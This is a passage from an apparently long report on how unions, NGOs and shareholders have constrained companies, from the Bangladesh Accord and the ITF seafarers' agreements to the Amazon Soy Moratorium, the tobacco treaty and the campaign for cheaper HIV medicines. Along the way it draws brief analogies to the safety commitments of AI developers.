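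Before the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed in 2013, unions and campaign groups had drafted a safety contract, but only PVH (the owner of Calvin Klein) and the German retailer Tchibo had signed it. Within about a month of the collapse, more than thirty companies had signed a revised version, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. The campaigners had spent years building the alliance and writing the terms, but most brands did not feel enough pressure to sign until more than a thousand people had died.

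Devex's *5 years after Rana Plaza, worker safety has improved* puts the eventual number of signatories at 220 foreign brands, most of them European. The contract worked as follows:

1. A brand signed a five-year agreement with two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, and their Bangladeshi affiliates. It disclosed which factories it used and paid towards the programme according to how much it bought, up to $500,000 a year.
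2. Engineers working for the Accord, under a chief inspector independent of the companies, checked each factory for fire, electrical and structural dangers. The Accord published their reports with a timetable for repairs.
3. The factory carried out the repairs. The brand had to make sure that the factory could afford them, for instance through higher prices or a loan. If a factory closed for the work, its employees were to keep their jobs and pay for up to six months.
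4. If a factory refused to cooperate after warnings, every brand in the Accord had to stop buying from it.
5. If a union believed that a brand had broken the contract, it could complain to a committee with equal numbers of company and union members and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. Either side could then go to binding arbitration, and ask a court in the brand's home country to enforce the result.

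The contract also protected workers who refused to enter a building they reasonably thought unsafe, which the workers at Rana Plaza had badly needed.

In 2016 the unions brought cases against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, accusing them of failing to make suppliers carry out repairs on time and failing to help pay for the repairs. Both brands settled. In January 2018 one of them agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a union fund for supply-chain workers. These are small sums for a multinational retailer, but workers at Nike's suppliers had no comparable way to make Nike pay for breaches of its code.

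Many North American companies, including Walmart and Gap, set up a separate programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. It also inspected factories and required repairs, but unions weren't parties to it and couldn't take the member companies to arbitration.

### What the Accord changed and what it left alone

The Century Foundation's *Creating a Stronger Voice for Workers* credits the Accord with stronger safety protection for more than two million workers. The Accord's effect is hard to measure because several other things changed at the same time. The government raised the industry's minimum wage by 77 per cent in late 2013, and buyers became more reluctant to use suppliers that subcontracted to smaller workshops.

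*The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers* estimates the combined effect from six rounds of Bangladesh's labour force survey. It compares garment workers with other workers before and after the collapse, both in the districts with most of the export factories and elsewhere. Working conditions improved by 0.80 standard deviations on an index that includes injuries, harassment, sick leave and written contracts, without a fall in wages. In a bell-shaped distribution, a gain of that size would put an average worker ahead of about 79 per cent of workers before the collapse. However, the wage result may depend on the comparison group, because an earlier analysis of the same surveys with different comparison industries found harm to workers on several measures.

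*Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff* reports a much bleaker result for jobs. It compares Bangladesh with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other places chosen to match its garment industry before 2013. By 2016 Bangladesh had 33.3 per cent fewer garment factories than this comparison predicted, and by 2017 it had 28.3 per cent fewer garment workers. If that is right, the workers who stayed got safer jobs, but there were far fewer jobs than there would otherwise have been. However, the method can't easily separate the effects of the safety agreements from those of the minimum wage rise or anything else that happened only in Bangladesh. The estimate also covers the Alliance, so it can't isolate the effect of legally binding terms.

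The Accord had little effect on how much brands paid for clothes. Anner (2018), in *Binding Power*, found that the price paid to Bangladeshi suppliers had fallen by 13 per cent since Rana Plaza. A brand could therefore help a supplier find money for fire doors and still press it for a lower price on the next order. Five years after the collapse, Devex reported that workers in the monitored factories were safer but still struggled on low wages and were afraid to report problems. Sultan and Antar (2023), in *Ten Years After Rana Plaza*, listed decent wages and worker voice among the goals still to be achieved.

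The original Accord ended in 2018, and a successor extended its safety committees and training to more factories. Factory owners and the Bangladeshi government wanted the foreign-run body out of the country. After a long court dispute, the RMG Sustainability Council, a Bangladeshi organisation in which factory owners, brands and unions have seats, took over its inspections in 2020. The brands' legal duties continued through the International Accord of 2021, which added a programme in Pakistan. A further three-year agreement took effect in November 2023 and renews automatically for another three years. The brands' legal duties have therefore lasted well beyond the publicity that led to them, although factory owners gained a share of control over inspections.

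Unions have won similar contracts elsewhere. A study for the US Department of Labor (Anner and Fischer-Daly, 2023) examined enforceable agreements with brands covering factories in Honduras, India, Lesotho and Pakistan as well as Bangladesh. In Lesotho, after reports of widespread sexual abuse in jeans factories, Levi Strauss and two other American companies agreed in 2019 to reduce orders if their supplier broke its agreement with local unions and women's groups.

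### How dockers gave seafarers a global wage

Shipping shows what unions can do when their allies control something the employer needs every day. A Greek owner can register a ship in Panama, hire a Filipino crew and so avoid Greek unions and labour law. Unions call this a flag of convenience. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), a global union federation, has campaigned against the practice since 1948. It has succeeded in bargaining over pay on many of these ships, though it never persuaded owners to return them to national flags.

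A seafarer on such a ship has very little power. He may be thousands of miles from home and depend on the owner for his ticket back. But the ship has to enter port, and the owner loses money while it waits there. Lillie (2005), in *Union Networks and Global Unionism in Maritime Shipping*, explains how the ITF used the dockers' leverage on the seafarers' behalf. Its inspectors board ships, check contracts and wage records, and ask the owner to pay what he owes or sign an agreement that meets the federation's minimum terms. If he refuses, dockers may decline to work on the ship, where local law and their own union allow it.

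The ITF reports that dockers in Abidjan, Ivory Coast, met the unpaid crew of the Confidence 1 and for five days resisted pressure from the ship's agent and the cargo's owner. The company paid off fourteen of the crew and sent them home. Two weeks later the remaining five received more than $49,000 in wages. If keeping the ship idle cost $10,000 a day, a purely illustrative figure, the five-day delay would have cost about as much as those five men were owed, and a longer one would have cost more.

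Dockers also benefit from the alliance. Lillie found that port unions drew on the ITF's growing influence to fight employers who tried to break them. The seafarers' agreement later gained a Dockers' Clause, which supports dockers' claim to lashing (securing cargo). In Maritime Professional's *IBF secures the rights of dockers to do lashing*, the head of the ITF's dockers' section called it a win for both groups. These benefits probably help explain why the alliance has lasted, since dockers don't have to act out of sympathy alone.

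As more ships came under pressure, employers saw a benefit in organising too. *Global Collective Bargaining on Flag of Convenience Shipping* (Lillie, 2004) describes how the ITF and an international employers' committee came to negotiate pay scales for crews from many countries. They and other employers' groups have bargained through the International Bargaining Forum since 2003. Bargaining gave owners predictable wages and less risk of delay. This fits Galbraith's account of countervailing power, in which organisation on one side prompts organisation on the other.

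Nautilus Federation's *International Bargaining Forum agrees 2026-2027 pay rise for seafarers* reports pay increases of 3.5 per cent in 2026 and 1.5 per cent in 2027 for more than 250,000 seafarers. AMOSUP, a Filipino seafarers' union, puts the number above 400,000. In its bulletin, the ITF (2026) counts 412,350 seafarers under 15,985 agreements of all kinds at the end of 2025. That would be a little over a fifth of seafarers worldwide, whom the industry estimates at about 1.9 million.

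The same bulletin shows how much these agreements depend on continual enforcement. In 2025 inspectors carried out 10,668 inspections, found problems in 8,403 of them and recovered $60.9 million in unpaid wages. Inspectors presumably target ships they expect to have problems, so the proportion doesn't describe shipping as a whole. Owners abandoned 409 ships and 4,595 seafarers that year, both records. Threatening to delay a ship has little effect on an owner who has already decided to abandon it. IHRB's *Will new amendments to the 2025 Maritime Labour Convention advance seafarer rights* blames weak enforcement by the countries that register such ships.

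The law also limits what dockers can do. Britain bans most solidarity strikes, as the Liverpool dockers found. In 2007, the European Court of Justice held in a dispute between the ITF and the ferry company Viking Line that industrial action against a company's move to another member state must be justified and proportionate.

### What made an agreement enforceable

Nike's code, the Accord and the seafarers' agreements all contain promises about working conditions. They differ mainly in what happens when a company breaks those promises.

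| | Nike's supplier code | Bangladesh Accord | Seafarers' agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can demand compliance | Nike | Unions that signed the contract | Seafarers' unions and the ITF |
| Who checks | Nike's staff and hired auditors | Independent inspectors, who publish reports | ITF inspectors in ports |
| Cost of a breach | Nike may cut orders, if it chooses | Factory loses all Accord buyers; brand faces arbitration | Back pay, legal claims and possible delays in port |
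| What it leaves out | Nike's own prices and deadlines | Wages and the price of clothes | Owners who refuse to sign or abandon ships |

A company that writes its own code of conduct can weaken it or overlook a breach, and workers usually have no right to object. Under the Accord, their unions had a right to complain, and a forum could order a brand to act. The rules also required the brand, which had the money, to pay part of the cost.

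But a binding contract doesn't create leverage by itself. Brands signed the Accord when Rana Plaza was in the news and they badly needed to show they had acted. Arbitration then let the unions use some of that leverage three years later, when far fewer customers were paying attention. Shipowners mostly sign because a refusal could soon delay a ship, and that threat is credible only while the ITF has enough dockers willing to carry it out. A global framework agreement with neither arbitration nor a credible threat may be little stronger than a code of conduct, even if a union has signed it.

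The safety commitments that AI developers have made to governments look much more like Nike's code than like the Accord. The companies largely decide what counts as compliance, and no outside group can take them to arbitration for missing a promised evaluation. The Accord's design would suit some AI disputes better than others. A developer that hires contractors to label data is much like a clothing brand, and could promise data workers' unions that it would drop any contractor that mistreats workers. If the complaint is about the developer's own models, the developer is like the factory and its large business customers are like the brands. Those customers would have to promise to stop buying from the developer if it broke the agreement, and to sign before they became too dependent on its model to leave.

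## What consumer, environmental and shareholder campaigns have won, and whether it lasted

Shoppers, environmental groups and small shareholders have less direct leverage than dockers, who can keep a ship in port. They usually have to threaten a company's reputation or persuade a bigger customer to put pressure on it. They have won real concessions this way, including a ban on buying soy from newly cleared Amazon land. The ban lasted nearly twenty years, until the main traders abandoned it in January 2026 after Brazilian states made it expensive to keep.

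### How often boycotts win anything

Much of the statistical evidence comes from Brayden King, who teaches management at Northwestern University. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, King (2008) studied why some boycotted companies give in and others don't, using newspaper reports of boycotts in the United States between 1990 and 2005. About a quarter of the companies conceded something. King found that companies were more likely to concede when the boycott got a lot of press coverage, and especially when their reputation or sales had already been falling.

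Some of these concessions cost very little. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) gives the example of Toyota, which in 2001 ran an advertisement showing a Black man with a gold Toyota logo on his tooth. After Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition called a boycott, Toyota withdrew the advertisement, which was easy. It also announced that it would raise its budget for spending with minority businesses by 35 per cent, which could have been expensive if it followed through.

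Other companies respond with publicity. When a Christian group boycotted Burger King in 1990 for sponsoring television shows it considered immoral, the company bought newspaper advertisements declaring its support for traditional values on television. McDonnell and King call such messages prosocial claims, which improve a company's image without conceding anything to its critics. The success rate would probably be well below a quarter if only costly and lasting changes in conduct counted.

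But small responses sometimes lead to larger ones. Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change* describes a study of 300 large American companies between 1993 and 2009. The companies that activists targeted most often were the most likely to make early changes, such as setting up a board committee on social responsibility, that led to broader reforms later. An AI developer's new safety committee might therefore be useful to campaigners even if it does little at first.

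### Why reputation seems to matter more than sales

Boycotts work mainly by damaging a company's reputation, according to King's research as reported in CorpComms Magazine's *It's time to talk to the activists* (2021). Consumers rarely change what they buy, even when they publicly support a boycott, so sales don't slump. But press coverage makes the company's employees, investors and business customers pay attention to the complaint. Bregman's case for the ChatGPT boycott, by contrast, relied partly on how easily people can cancel.

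King and Sarah Soule's study of protests supports this. They took 342 protests against American companies from New York Times reports published between 1962 and 1990. For each company, they calculated the abnormal return, which is the difference between the actual change in its share price and the change expected from its usual relationship to the market. If a share that normally moves in line with the market falls by 1 per cent while the market stays flat, its abnormal return is minus 1 per cent.

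Over the 26 days around a protest, the target company's shares fell on average by about 1 per cent more than expected. The drop shrank to 0.4 per cent when King and Soule left out protests that coincided with other important company news, such as a lawsuit or an earnings announcement. Even this smaller drop would take $200 million off the value of a $50 billion company. Protests about workers or consumers lowered share prices considerably more than protests about other issues, and falls were larger when newspaper articles about the protest were longer. The size of the protest made no clear difference, and neither did an accompanying boycott, which should have deepened the fall if investors had feared lost sales.

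Protests lowered share prices less at companies that had been in the news a lot during the previous year. King and Soule argue that investors already knew a lot about these companies and learned little from the protest. This could be a problem for campaigners against AI developers, which are in the news almost every day.

### What the boycott figures leave out

These samples contain only campaigns that newspapers covered. Suppose activists call 1,000 boycotts, the national press covers 100, and 25 of those succeed. If all the others fail, the success rate is 25 per cent among the covered boycotts and 2.5 per cent among all boycotts. There is also a bias in the other direction, because a company that gives in to a private threat may never face a public boycott.

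Protesters also tended to target large companies that were performing badly. King and Soule adjusted for this and got similar results, but no adjustment can fully separate the effect of press coverage from the reasons for it. For example, reporters may write more about a boycott because the company already looks likely to give in.

The boycotts in King's data also differ from most cross-border campaigns. Religious grievances accounted for 23 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent for environmental concerns and 10 per cent for labour issues. All the boycotts took place before social media became important. King has since wondered whether activists now call so many boycotts that the public can't pay attention to any of them for long. He told the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research that companies might do better to "wait it out".

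### How the Amazon Soy Moratorium worked

According to *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026), soy was a major cause of deforestation in the Amazon in the early 2000s, and nearly a third of the crop's expansion directly replaced forest. The paper calls the moratorium the most effective voluntary supply-chain policy companies have ever adopted.

The Soy Moratorium followed a Greenpeace campaign in 2006. Rajão, Valdiones and colleagues (2026), in *End of the Soy Moratorium puts 13 million hectares in the Amazon*, say the campaign nearly set off a widespread boycott by large companies that bought Amazon soy, especially in Europe. Soy farmers sell an anonymous commodity, so they had little reputation to lose with European shoppers. The companies that used the soy had much more to lose, and they could press the traders who supplied them. The traders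 agreed not to buy or finance soy grown on Amazon land cleared after a cut-off date, which became July 2008. The Brazilian government later endorsed the agreement.

The Amazon Soy Moratorium worked because the traders who signed it bought about 90 per cent of the region's soy. A farmer who cleared forest could not easily sell the crop to a competitor, as would have been possible if only one trader had signed. The traders all followed the same rules and worked with NGOs to monitor the whole region by satellite, which made clearing hard to hide. They used the images to identify farms that had cleared more than 25 hectares and planted soy there.

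The traders excluded the whole farm, which made the penalty much larger. Suppose a farmer with 1,000 hectares of soy clears another 50. If traders refused only the crop from the new field, the farmer would risk very little and could pass some of it off as coming from the old fields. Under the pact, the farmer risked losing the main buyers for all 1,050 hectares.

In the 2022/23 season the traders blocked about 2,000 properties, or 5 per cent of the total. Some of the blocked farmers sold to cooperatives or smaller traders instead, usually at lower prices, according to Rajão and colleagues. Rausch and colleagues found no systematic difference in average prices between areas under the pact and nearby areas outside it. Both findings can be true, because a discount on 5 per cent of farms would barely change the average.

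### How much forest it saved

Farmers added about 6 million hectares of soy in the Amazon between 2008 and 2024, and only 4 per cent of this expansion replaced forest, down from 30 per cent earlier. This drop doesn't measure how much forest the pact saved, because Brazil was also improving its environmental enforcement, and farmers could have moved soy onto old pasture while ranchers cleared forest for new pasture.

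Rausch and colleagues give a more useful estimate by comparing deforestation with what would probably have happened without the pact. They report 35 per cent less deforestation over the first ten years in areas where soy might have expanded, or about 1.8 million hectares. The estimate includes land outside soy farms, because the pact also made it less profitable to clear forest in the hope that the land would later be valuable for soy. Some clearing may have moved to other regions such as the Cerrado, Brazil's savanna, but they still consider the pact a success after allowing for this.

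The demand was also fairly easy to meet. When the pact began, the Amazon had between 9.7 and 15 million hectares of cleared land suitable for soy, so farmers could more than triple the area they planted without cutting down much forest. The traders who signed expanded their presence in the region. An AI developer that delayed a model might have no comparable way to keep growing.

### Why the traders left

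Soy growers had long complained that the pact was stricter than the law. Brazil's Forest Code requires landowners in the Amazon to preserve 80 per cent of their land but lets them clear the rest, while the pact penalised any clearing. Some politicians also objected to foreign buyers deciding what Brazilians could do with their land. This is a serious objection to private rules in general, but it applied to few of the farms that traders blocked. By the traders' own assessment, 97 per cent of the deforestation on those farms was unauthorised.

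The growers' allies put pressure on the traders in two ways. Mato Grosso, Brazil's largest soy-producing state, and other states passed laws withdrawing tax benefits from companies whose environmental commitments went beyond legal requirements. Brazil's competition authority also investigated whether the traders had acted as a cartel. The pact was vulnerable to this accusation because it needed nearly all the big buyers to refuse the same farms. AI developers that agreed among themselves to slow down could face the same accusation.

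On 5 January 2026 the soy traders' association, Abiove, announced that it was pulling out of the Amazon deforestation pact. Its members include Cargill, Bunge, Amaggi and ADM (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Brazil*, 2026). The change in tax law, which took effect on 1 January, was a key factor in the withdrawal, according to The Cattle Site's *Brazil soy traders move to exit Amazon deforestation pact* (2026). Abiove told DW that it would continue to follow the Forest Code.

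By then the traders were certain to face a tax bill if they stayed, while leaving might damage their reputations. Their customers had also changed. China now buys 30 per cent of the Amazon's soy and the European Union 19 per cent, so a European boycott would have threatened only a limited part of the traders' business.

In August, Brazil's Supreme Court ruled that both the pact and the state laws penalising it were constitutional. Sá Pessoa (2026), in *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy*, reported that Abiove welcomed the ruling but referred to the pact in the past tense. Mato Grosso's soy growers promised to fight any agreement that recreated it. At the end of November, Garattoni (2026), in *Fim de "moratória da soja" ameaça a Amazônia*, still described the pact as abandoned.

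Rausch and colleagues expect the end of the pact to cause about 1.4 million hectares of extra deforestation over ten years, plus or minus 0.67 million. They have a conflict of interest, because WWF-Switzerland funded their analysis and its Brazilian sister organisation belonged to the working group behind the pact. They also say that growers have little to gain, because soy farms have only about 60,000 hectares of forest that their owners could still legally clear, less than 1 per cent of the area under soy. They suspect that people who profit from opening up new land were behind at least part of the opposition to the pact.

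### Two oil companies in Ecuador

Shareholders can put a question to a company's management even if they own very few shares. McAteer and Pulver compared two networks that tried this with American oil companies working in the Ecuadorian Amazon. The network that targeted Burlington Resources did better than the one that targeted Chevron.

Burlington Resources, a Houston oil company, wanted to drill in Ecuador on land where indigenous communities opposed it. In November 2003 an investment firm filed a shareholder resolution on behalf of a church pension fund, asking the company to adopt a policy on indigenous peoples (Amazon Watch, *Controversial Oil Projects in the Amazon Spark Shareholder Resolution*, 2003). The following April, Pablo Tsere, an indigenous leader from the area, flew to Houston and attended the shareholders' meeting (Romero, *Burlington Resources' Plans for Ecuador Run Into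 Opposition*, 2004).

The dispute with Chevron was about past damage. Chevron had merged with Texaco in 2001, and Ecuadorian plaintiffs accused a Texaco subsidiary of polluting rivers with 18.5 billion gallons of oily water. Chevron replied that it had followed the accepted practices of the time and paid $40 million for a clean-up that Ecuador's government approved, according to Amazon Watch's *Chevron Shoots Down Ecuador Shareholder Resolution Again*. The campaigners' side got about 9 per cent of votes at the 2005 annual meeting, and a resolution in 2009 got 7 per cent. A campaigner called the 2009 result a victory because Chevron had lobbied so hard against the resolution, but the vote did not bind the company to anything.

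McAteer and Pulver attribute the difference to how united each network was and how vulnerable its target was. The NGO Amazon Watch connected shareholders with Ecuadorian groups in both campaigns, so having a good intermediary can't explain it. Burlington was vulnerable because local communities had stalled its projects for years, which gave investors reason to doubt that it would ever get its oil out. Chevron didn't need the communities' permission, and an admission of fault might have cost it billions in court. It fought back, and in 2012 it subpoenaed Amnesty International's emails about the group's shareholder campaign, according to Amnesty International USA.

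Two cases can't show how much each factor mattered, since the weaker network also had the tougher target. Still, the comparison suggests a shareholder resolution works best when somebody else is already costing the company money. Resolutions at AI companies may therefore be more effective where residents are also delaying a data centre.

### What a Dutch evaluation could and couldn't establish

Most accounts of campaigns come from people who took part in them or sympathise with them. The Dutch foreign ministry had helped to fund several campaign groups, and its evaluation department commissioned a study to find out whether they were effective. *The effectiveness of Policy Influencing Lobby and Advocacy on Corporate Social Responsibility* (Fransen and de Winter, 2015) examined three campaigns: the Clean Clothes Campaign's work on factory safety in Bangladesh; the research group SOMO's work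 on pay and overtime in electronics factories, mostly in China; and a Dutch union body's support for the right to organise in Colombian coal mines.

The study used two methods to judge whether the campaigns had caused changes. The first was process tracing, which means reconstructing the events in each case step by step to see whether the campaign plausibly led to the company's decision. This drew on policy documents and 24 interviews, including some with the companies, to avoid relying on campaigners' accounts of their own success. The second was a comparison of the three cases to see which explanations fitted all of them.

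Fransen and de Winter acknowledge that this method can't measure how much influence each factor had or show that any was necessary. They list about nine factors, and the campaigns differed on most of them. The garment campaign had the longest history, the most specific demands, the best-organised network and the least contentious issue, and it also had the Rana Plaza disaster. Three cases are too few to tell which of these mattered most.

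The evaluation found that all three campaigns got their issues on the agenda, and that most of their activity also contributed to new company policies. Changes in practice were much harder to achieve, and Fransen and de Winter could judge them only from other people's reports. The garment campaign did best, because many companies signed the Bangladesh Accord, which met most of the campaigners' demands. Electronics companies wrote policies mainly with others in their industry and often ignored campaigners' requests.

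The coal campaign shows how a company can accept an issue while excluding the people who raised it. After years of pressure, Dutch energy companies joined a dialogue with NGOs and unions and for the first time reported where their coal came from, but not how much each company bought from each mine. They then moved to Bettercoal, a scheme with its own code for mines, and kept its audits confidential. Campaigners thought the companies had joined Bettercoal to avoid doing anything concrete. The companies considered it an improvement and said further public campaigning had become counterproductive.

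Fransen and de Winter also found that progress often depended on personal relationships, which end when people change jobs. They suggest that campaigners turn informal understandings into formal agreements. Strong local institutions also matter, because unions in Bangladesh or China have to make sure factories do what a European head office has promised.

Foreign help can also hinder a campaign. In *The geographic scope of environmental problems and the impact of internal support*, Plourde (2022) studied 102 actions by five national branches of Greenpeace in Europe. Support from the international organisation generally helped when the problem was international, but actions on local problems tended to succeed more often without it. One possible reason is that a national branch may have to change an action's focus to persuade other branches to join.

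### Which gains lasted

The boycott studies provide little evidence about whether concessions lasted, because they record whether a company conceded, not whether it kept its word. Votes at shareholder meetings provide even less evidence about this.

The soy pact has the best record. It began as a temporary measure, which the parties kept renewing until they agreed in 2016 to continue it indefinitely. By then few European shoppers probably remembered the original campaign, but monitoring had become routine and buyers still wanted assurances about their soy. Very little soy replaced forest even under President Jair Bolsonaro, whose government weakened environmental protection between 2019 and 2022. The pact outlasted his government but could not survive state governments taxing companies for taking part. Meissner had warned in 1953 that a power bloc might use the government to suppress its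 counterweights, and the growers came close to doing that.

A legally binding contract like the Bangladesh Accord would have made it harder for the traders to leave, but would not have restored their tax benefits. Relying on legislation would have been risky too. Rausch and colleagues report that as many as a quarter of soy properties have illegal deforestation, and landowners can often regularise a breach of the Forest Code afterwards. The pact, by contrast, permanently excluded land cleared after 2008. The researchers argue for combining stronger enforcement with a new buyers' agreement, perhaps using a public list of farms without recent deforestation, which a 2023 decree already allows the environment ministry to publish.

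Foreign governments may now put more pressure on Brazil than foreign shoppers do. In June 2026 the US Trade Representative cited Mato Grosso's law in a decision supporting a 25 per cent tariff on Brazil, saying that punishing companies for avoiding deforestation gave Brazilian producers an unfair advantage. The European Union has a law against importing products linked to deforestation but has weakened and delayed it.

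## Campaigns that constrained tobacco and drug companies through law

The Amazon soy traders could leave their pact once staying in it became expensive, but a cigarette company cannot opt out of an advertising ban, because the government can fine it or stop its sales. If lasting constraint needs the state, campaigns that won laws should have achieved more than those that won only promises.

Two campaigns from around 2000 help test whether civil society can constrain powerful companies. NGOs helped shape a global treaty on tobacco, and AIDS activists helped poor countries buy cheap copies of patented HIV medicines. Both industries were rich, and tobacco was about as concentrated as frontier AI is today. *The FCTC Turns 10* counts only five major tobacco companies worldwide. *Global Regime on Tobacco Control* (Mukherjee 2017) reports that the industry spent more than $9 billion on advertising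 and promotion in the United States alone in 2014.

### How NGOs joined the tobacco negotiations

The American lawyers Ruth Roemer and Allyn Taylor proposed a tobacco treaty in the early 1990s. According to *The Internationalisation of Tobacco Control, 1950–2010*, it became a reality only after Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway, took over the World Health Organization (WHO). Successful American lawsuits against cigarette companies had emboldened her. Negotiations opened in 1999, and WHO's member states adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in May 2003.

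NGOs founded the Framework Convention Alliance in October 1999 (Huber, 2007, *Role of Civil Society and the Formation of the Framework Convention Alliance*). By 2007 it had almost 300 member organisations from more than 100 countries. According to *WHO FCTC* (Huber and Arendt-Manning, 2025), the Alliance's members briefed delegates at the tobacco treaty talks, lobbied them in the hallways and argued for or against particular clauses in a newsletter they put out every morning. They met daily to agree on a common message, and worked with friendly governments, including Thailand, India, Canada and the African countries, against tobacco-producing countries that wanted a weak and non-binding text.

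Laurent Huber was the alliance's first director, so his high opinion of its influence needs outside support. Gregory Jacob, a member of the American delegation who disagreed with many of the alliance's positions, wrote that the NGOs "exerted tremendous influence over the course of the negotiations" and that much of their information was valuable and accurate. Jacob may have exaggerated his opponents' strength, but he had watched them at work.

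After 2003 the alliance turned to ratification, because each government still had to accept the treaty at home. As the deadline for signing approached, its members visited countries' UN missions in New York one after another. The alliance also gave small grants to national campaigns. The treaty came into force in February 2005 and now has 183 parties.

### What the companies' own documents contributed

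In 1994 an anonymous source sent thousands of pages of internal papers from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson to Stanton Glantz, a researcher in California. Lawsuits by American states then forced the industry to release millions more. WHO set up an inquiry into what the documents revealed about the companies' dealings with WHO.

The inquiry reported in 2000 that the companies had worked against WHO's tobacco programme since the early 1980s. Mukherjee writes that they tried to get its budget cut, set other UN agencies against it, distorted its research and told developing countries that tobacco control was a rich countries' project. The following year, WHO's member states passed a resolution on the findings. WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3* quote its statement that the industry had operated "with the express intention of subverting the role of governments and of WHO".

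The companies wanted voluntary codes and self-regulation instead of a treaty, which was hard to argue for once delegates could read how the companies had behaved in private. Mukherjee credits the inquiry with the industry's eventual exclusion from the formal negotiations. Campaigners had long accused the companies of sabotage, and now they could quote the companies' own memos. Most of those memos came from litigation, so the campaign's best information depended on courts' power to make companies hand it over.

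### What the treaty requires

The treaty binds governments, which then have to pass laws that bind companies. It gives each country three years to require health warnings on cigarette packets (WHO, 2003). Within five years, a country must act on a comprehensive ban on advertising, promotion and sponsorship, as far as its constitution allows. Countries must also protect people from smoke in indoor workplaces, on public transport and in indoor public places. The parties recognise that taxes are an effective way to reduce smoking, but the treaty leaves taxation to each government.

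Article 5.3, which deals with lobbying, requires governments setting health policy on tobacco to "act to protect these policies from commercial and other vested interests" of the industry, in accordance with national law. The duty covers officials in any government body that could help make such policy, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Brief Summary of WHO FCTC Articles and Key Provisions* (2026). Finance ministries therefore have to follow it as well as health ministries.

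Erman and Furendal warned that AI companies sit in the same forums as their critics and have far more influence there. Article 5.3 is one way to address this, but it would be hard to copy for AI because regulators still learn much of what they know about frontier models from the companies that build them. Health officials didn't depend on tobacco companies in this way to learn what cigarettes do to people.

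### What the treaty did to policy and to smoking

The treaty seems to have affected policy. Huber and Arendt-Manning recall that in 2000 no country had comprehensive smoke-free laws. *WHO FCTC as a Pioneering and Learning Instrument* describes an expert group that visited twelve countries and drew on a review of the research. The group concluded that the treaty had contributed to rapid progress on smoke-free areas and packet labels, and to some progress on taxes. It also found that the treaty had mattered most in countries that had no effective tobacco control before. Much of this evidence comes from interviews with people involved in tobacco control, who have reason to value the treaty.

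Governments can also repeal these laws. New Zealand repealed a smoke-free law that researchers had predicted would reduce smoking greatly and quickly, according to the University of Otago. Governments are also wary of going further. At a meeting in November 2025, the alliance's successor complained that countries had resisted a text that only invited them to consider 16 stronger measures, Tobacco Reporter's *‘Forward-Looking Measures’ Spark Tension at COP11* reported.

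It is much less clear that the treaty reduced smoking. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues, 2019) studied cigarette consumption in 71 countries between 1970 and 2015. Consumption per adult had been falling worldwide since about 1985, so a further fall after 2003 would not by itself show that the treaty worked. The study found that worldwide consumption did not fall faster after 2003 than before, nor did it fall below the level predicted from each country's economy, politics and tobacco industry.

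The global average combined opposite results in richer and poorer countries. By 2013, adults in high-income countries were smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than predicted, while adults in low- and middle-income countries were smoking over 500 more. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that the companies may have moved their marketing and lobbying to countries with weaker rules. Rising incomes, which made cigarettes more affordable, could also explain part of the increase.

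Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues (2024), in *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention*, found a more favourable result. They left out China and looked at the ages when people usually start or give up smoking. Ten years after ratification, 170 countries had 24 million fewer smokers under 25 than expected from earlier trends, and 2 million more people aged 45 to 59 had quit. The estimate for young smokers is very uncertain, ranging from 0.4 million to 47.6 million.

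The two studies also disagree about where the treaty worked. Paraje and colleagues found the biggest improvement among young people in low-income countries and a slower decline than before in rich ones. Both results could be right, because a country can have fewer teenage smokers while its existing smokers buy more cigarettes. But nearly every country joined the treaty, so neither study has a good comparison group of countries that stayed out.

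Smoking among under-25s fell faster in countries that raised tobacco taxes. In the 23 countries where the tax share of the price rose by at least 10 percentage points around the time of ratification, it fell about 2.1 per cent a year faster than the earlier trend, compared with 0.7 per cent in the others. Governments that raised taxes may also have done more to reduce smoking in other ways, which could explain part of the difference. Still, taxation appears to be the most effective measure, and it is the one on which the treaty requires the least.

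The treaty also did not stop the industry from growing. Mukherjee reports that British American Tobacco's revenue rose by 26 per cent between 2008 and 2013, and Philip Morris International's by 45 per cent between 2007 and 2014. The companies had to make costly and lasting changes to their packets and advertising in many countries, but together they still sold more than a trillion cigarettes a year.

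### How activists won cheaper HIV medicines

By the late 1990s, combinations of antiretroviral drugs had turned HIV from a death sentence into a manageable illness in rich countries. They cost $10,000 to $15,000 per patient per year. A trade agreement known as TRIPS, which every member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) had to accept, required countries to grant 20-year patents on medicines, although developing countries had extra time to comply. 't Hoen, Berger and colleagues (2011), in *Driving a decade of change*, describe the campaign that followed:

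1. In 1997 South Africa amended its Medicines Act to make cheap medicines easier to obtain. Early the next year a group of drug companies sued the government, arguing that the change violated the constitution and TRIPS. Most accounts give their number as 39, though 't Hoen and colleagues count 41 at the start.
2. In 1999 NGOs and health officials met in Geneva to discuss compulsory licences. With such a licence, a government lets another manufacturer make a patented drug in return for a payment to the patent holder. Canada had granted 613 of them between 1969 and 1992, but few health campaigners knew much about them.
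3. In 2000 five companies offered discounts to developing countries, mostly without publishing their prices. At that year's International AIDS Conference in Durban, the Treatment Action Campaign, a South African group, and its partners organised a march for access to treatment.
4. In early 2001 Cipla, an Indian maker of generic drugs (copies of branded ones), publicly offered a three-drug combination to any country for $350 a year. The lowest published price from the brand companies was about $1,000.
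5. The Treatment Action Campaign joined the South African case as a friend of the court, a party that can submit arguments without suing or being sued. Its brief drew attention to the patients who could not get treatment. After protests in many countries, the companies dropped the case in April 2001.
6. In November 2001 the WTO's members adopted the Doha Declaration. It said that countries "can and should" interpret TRIPS in a way that protects public health and promotes access to medicines for all.

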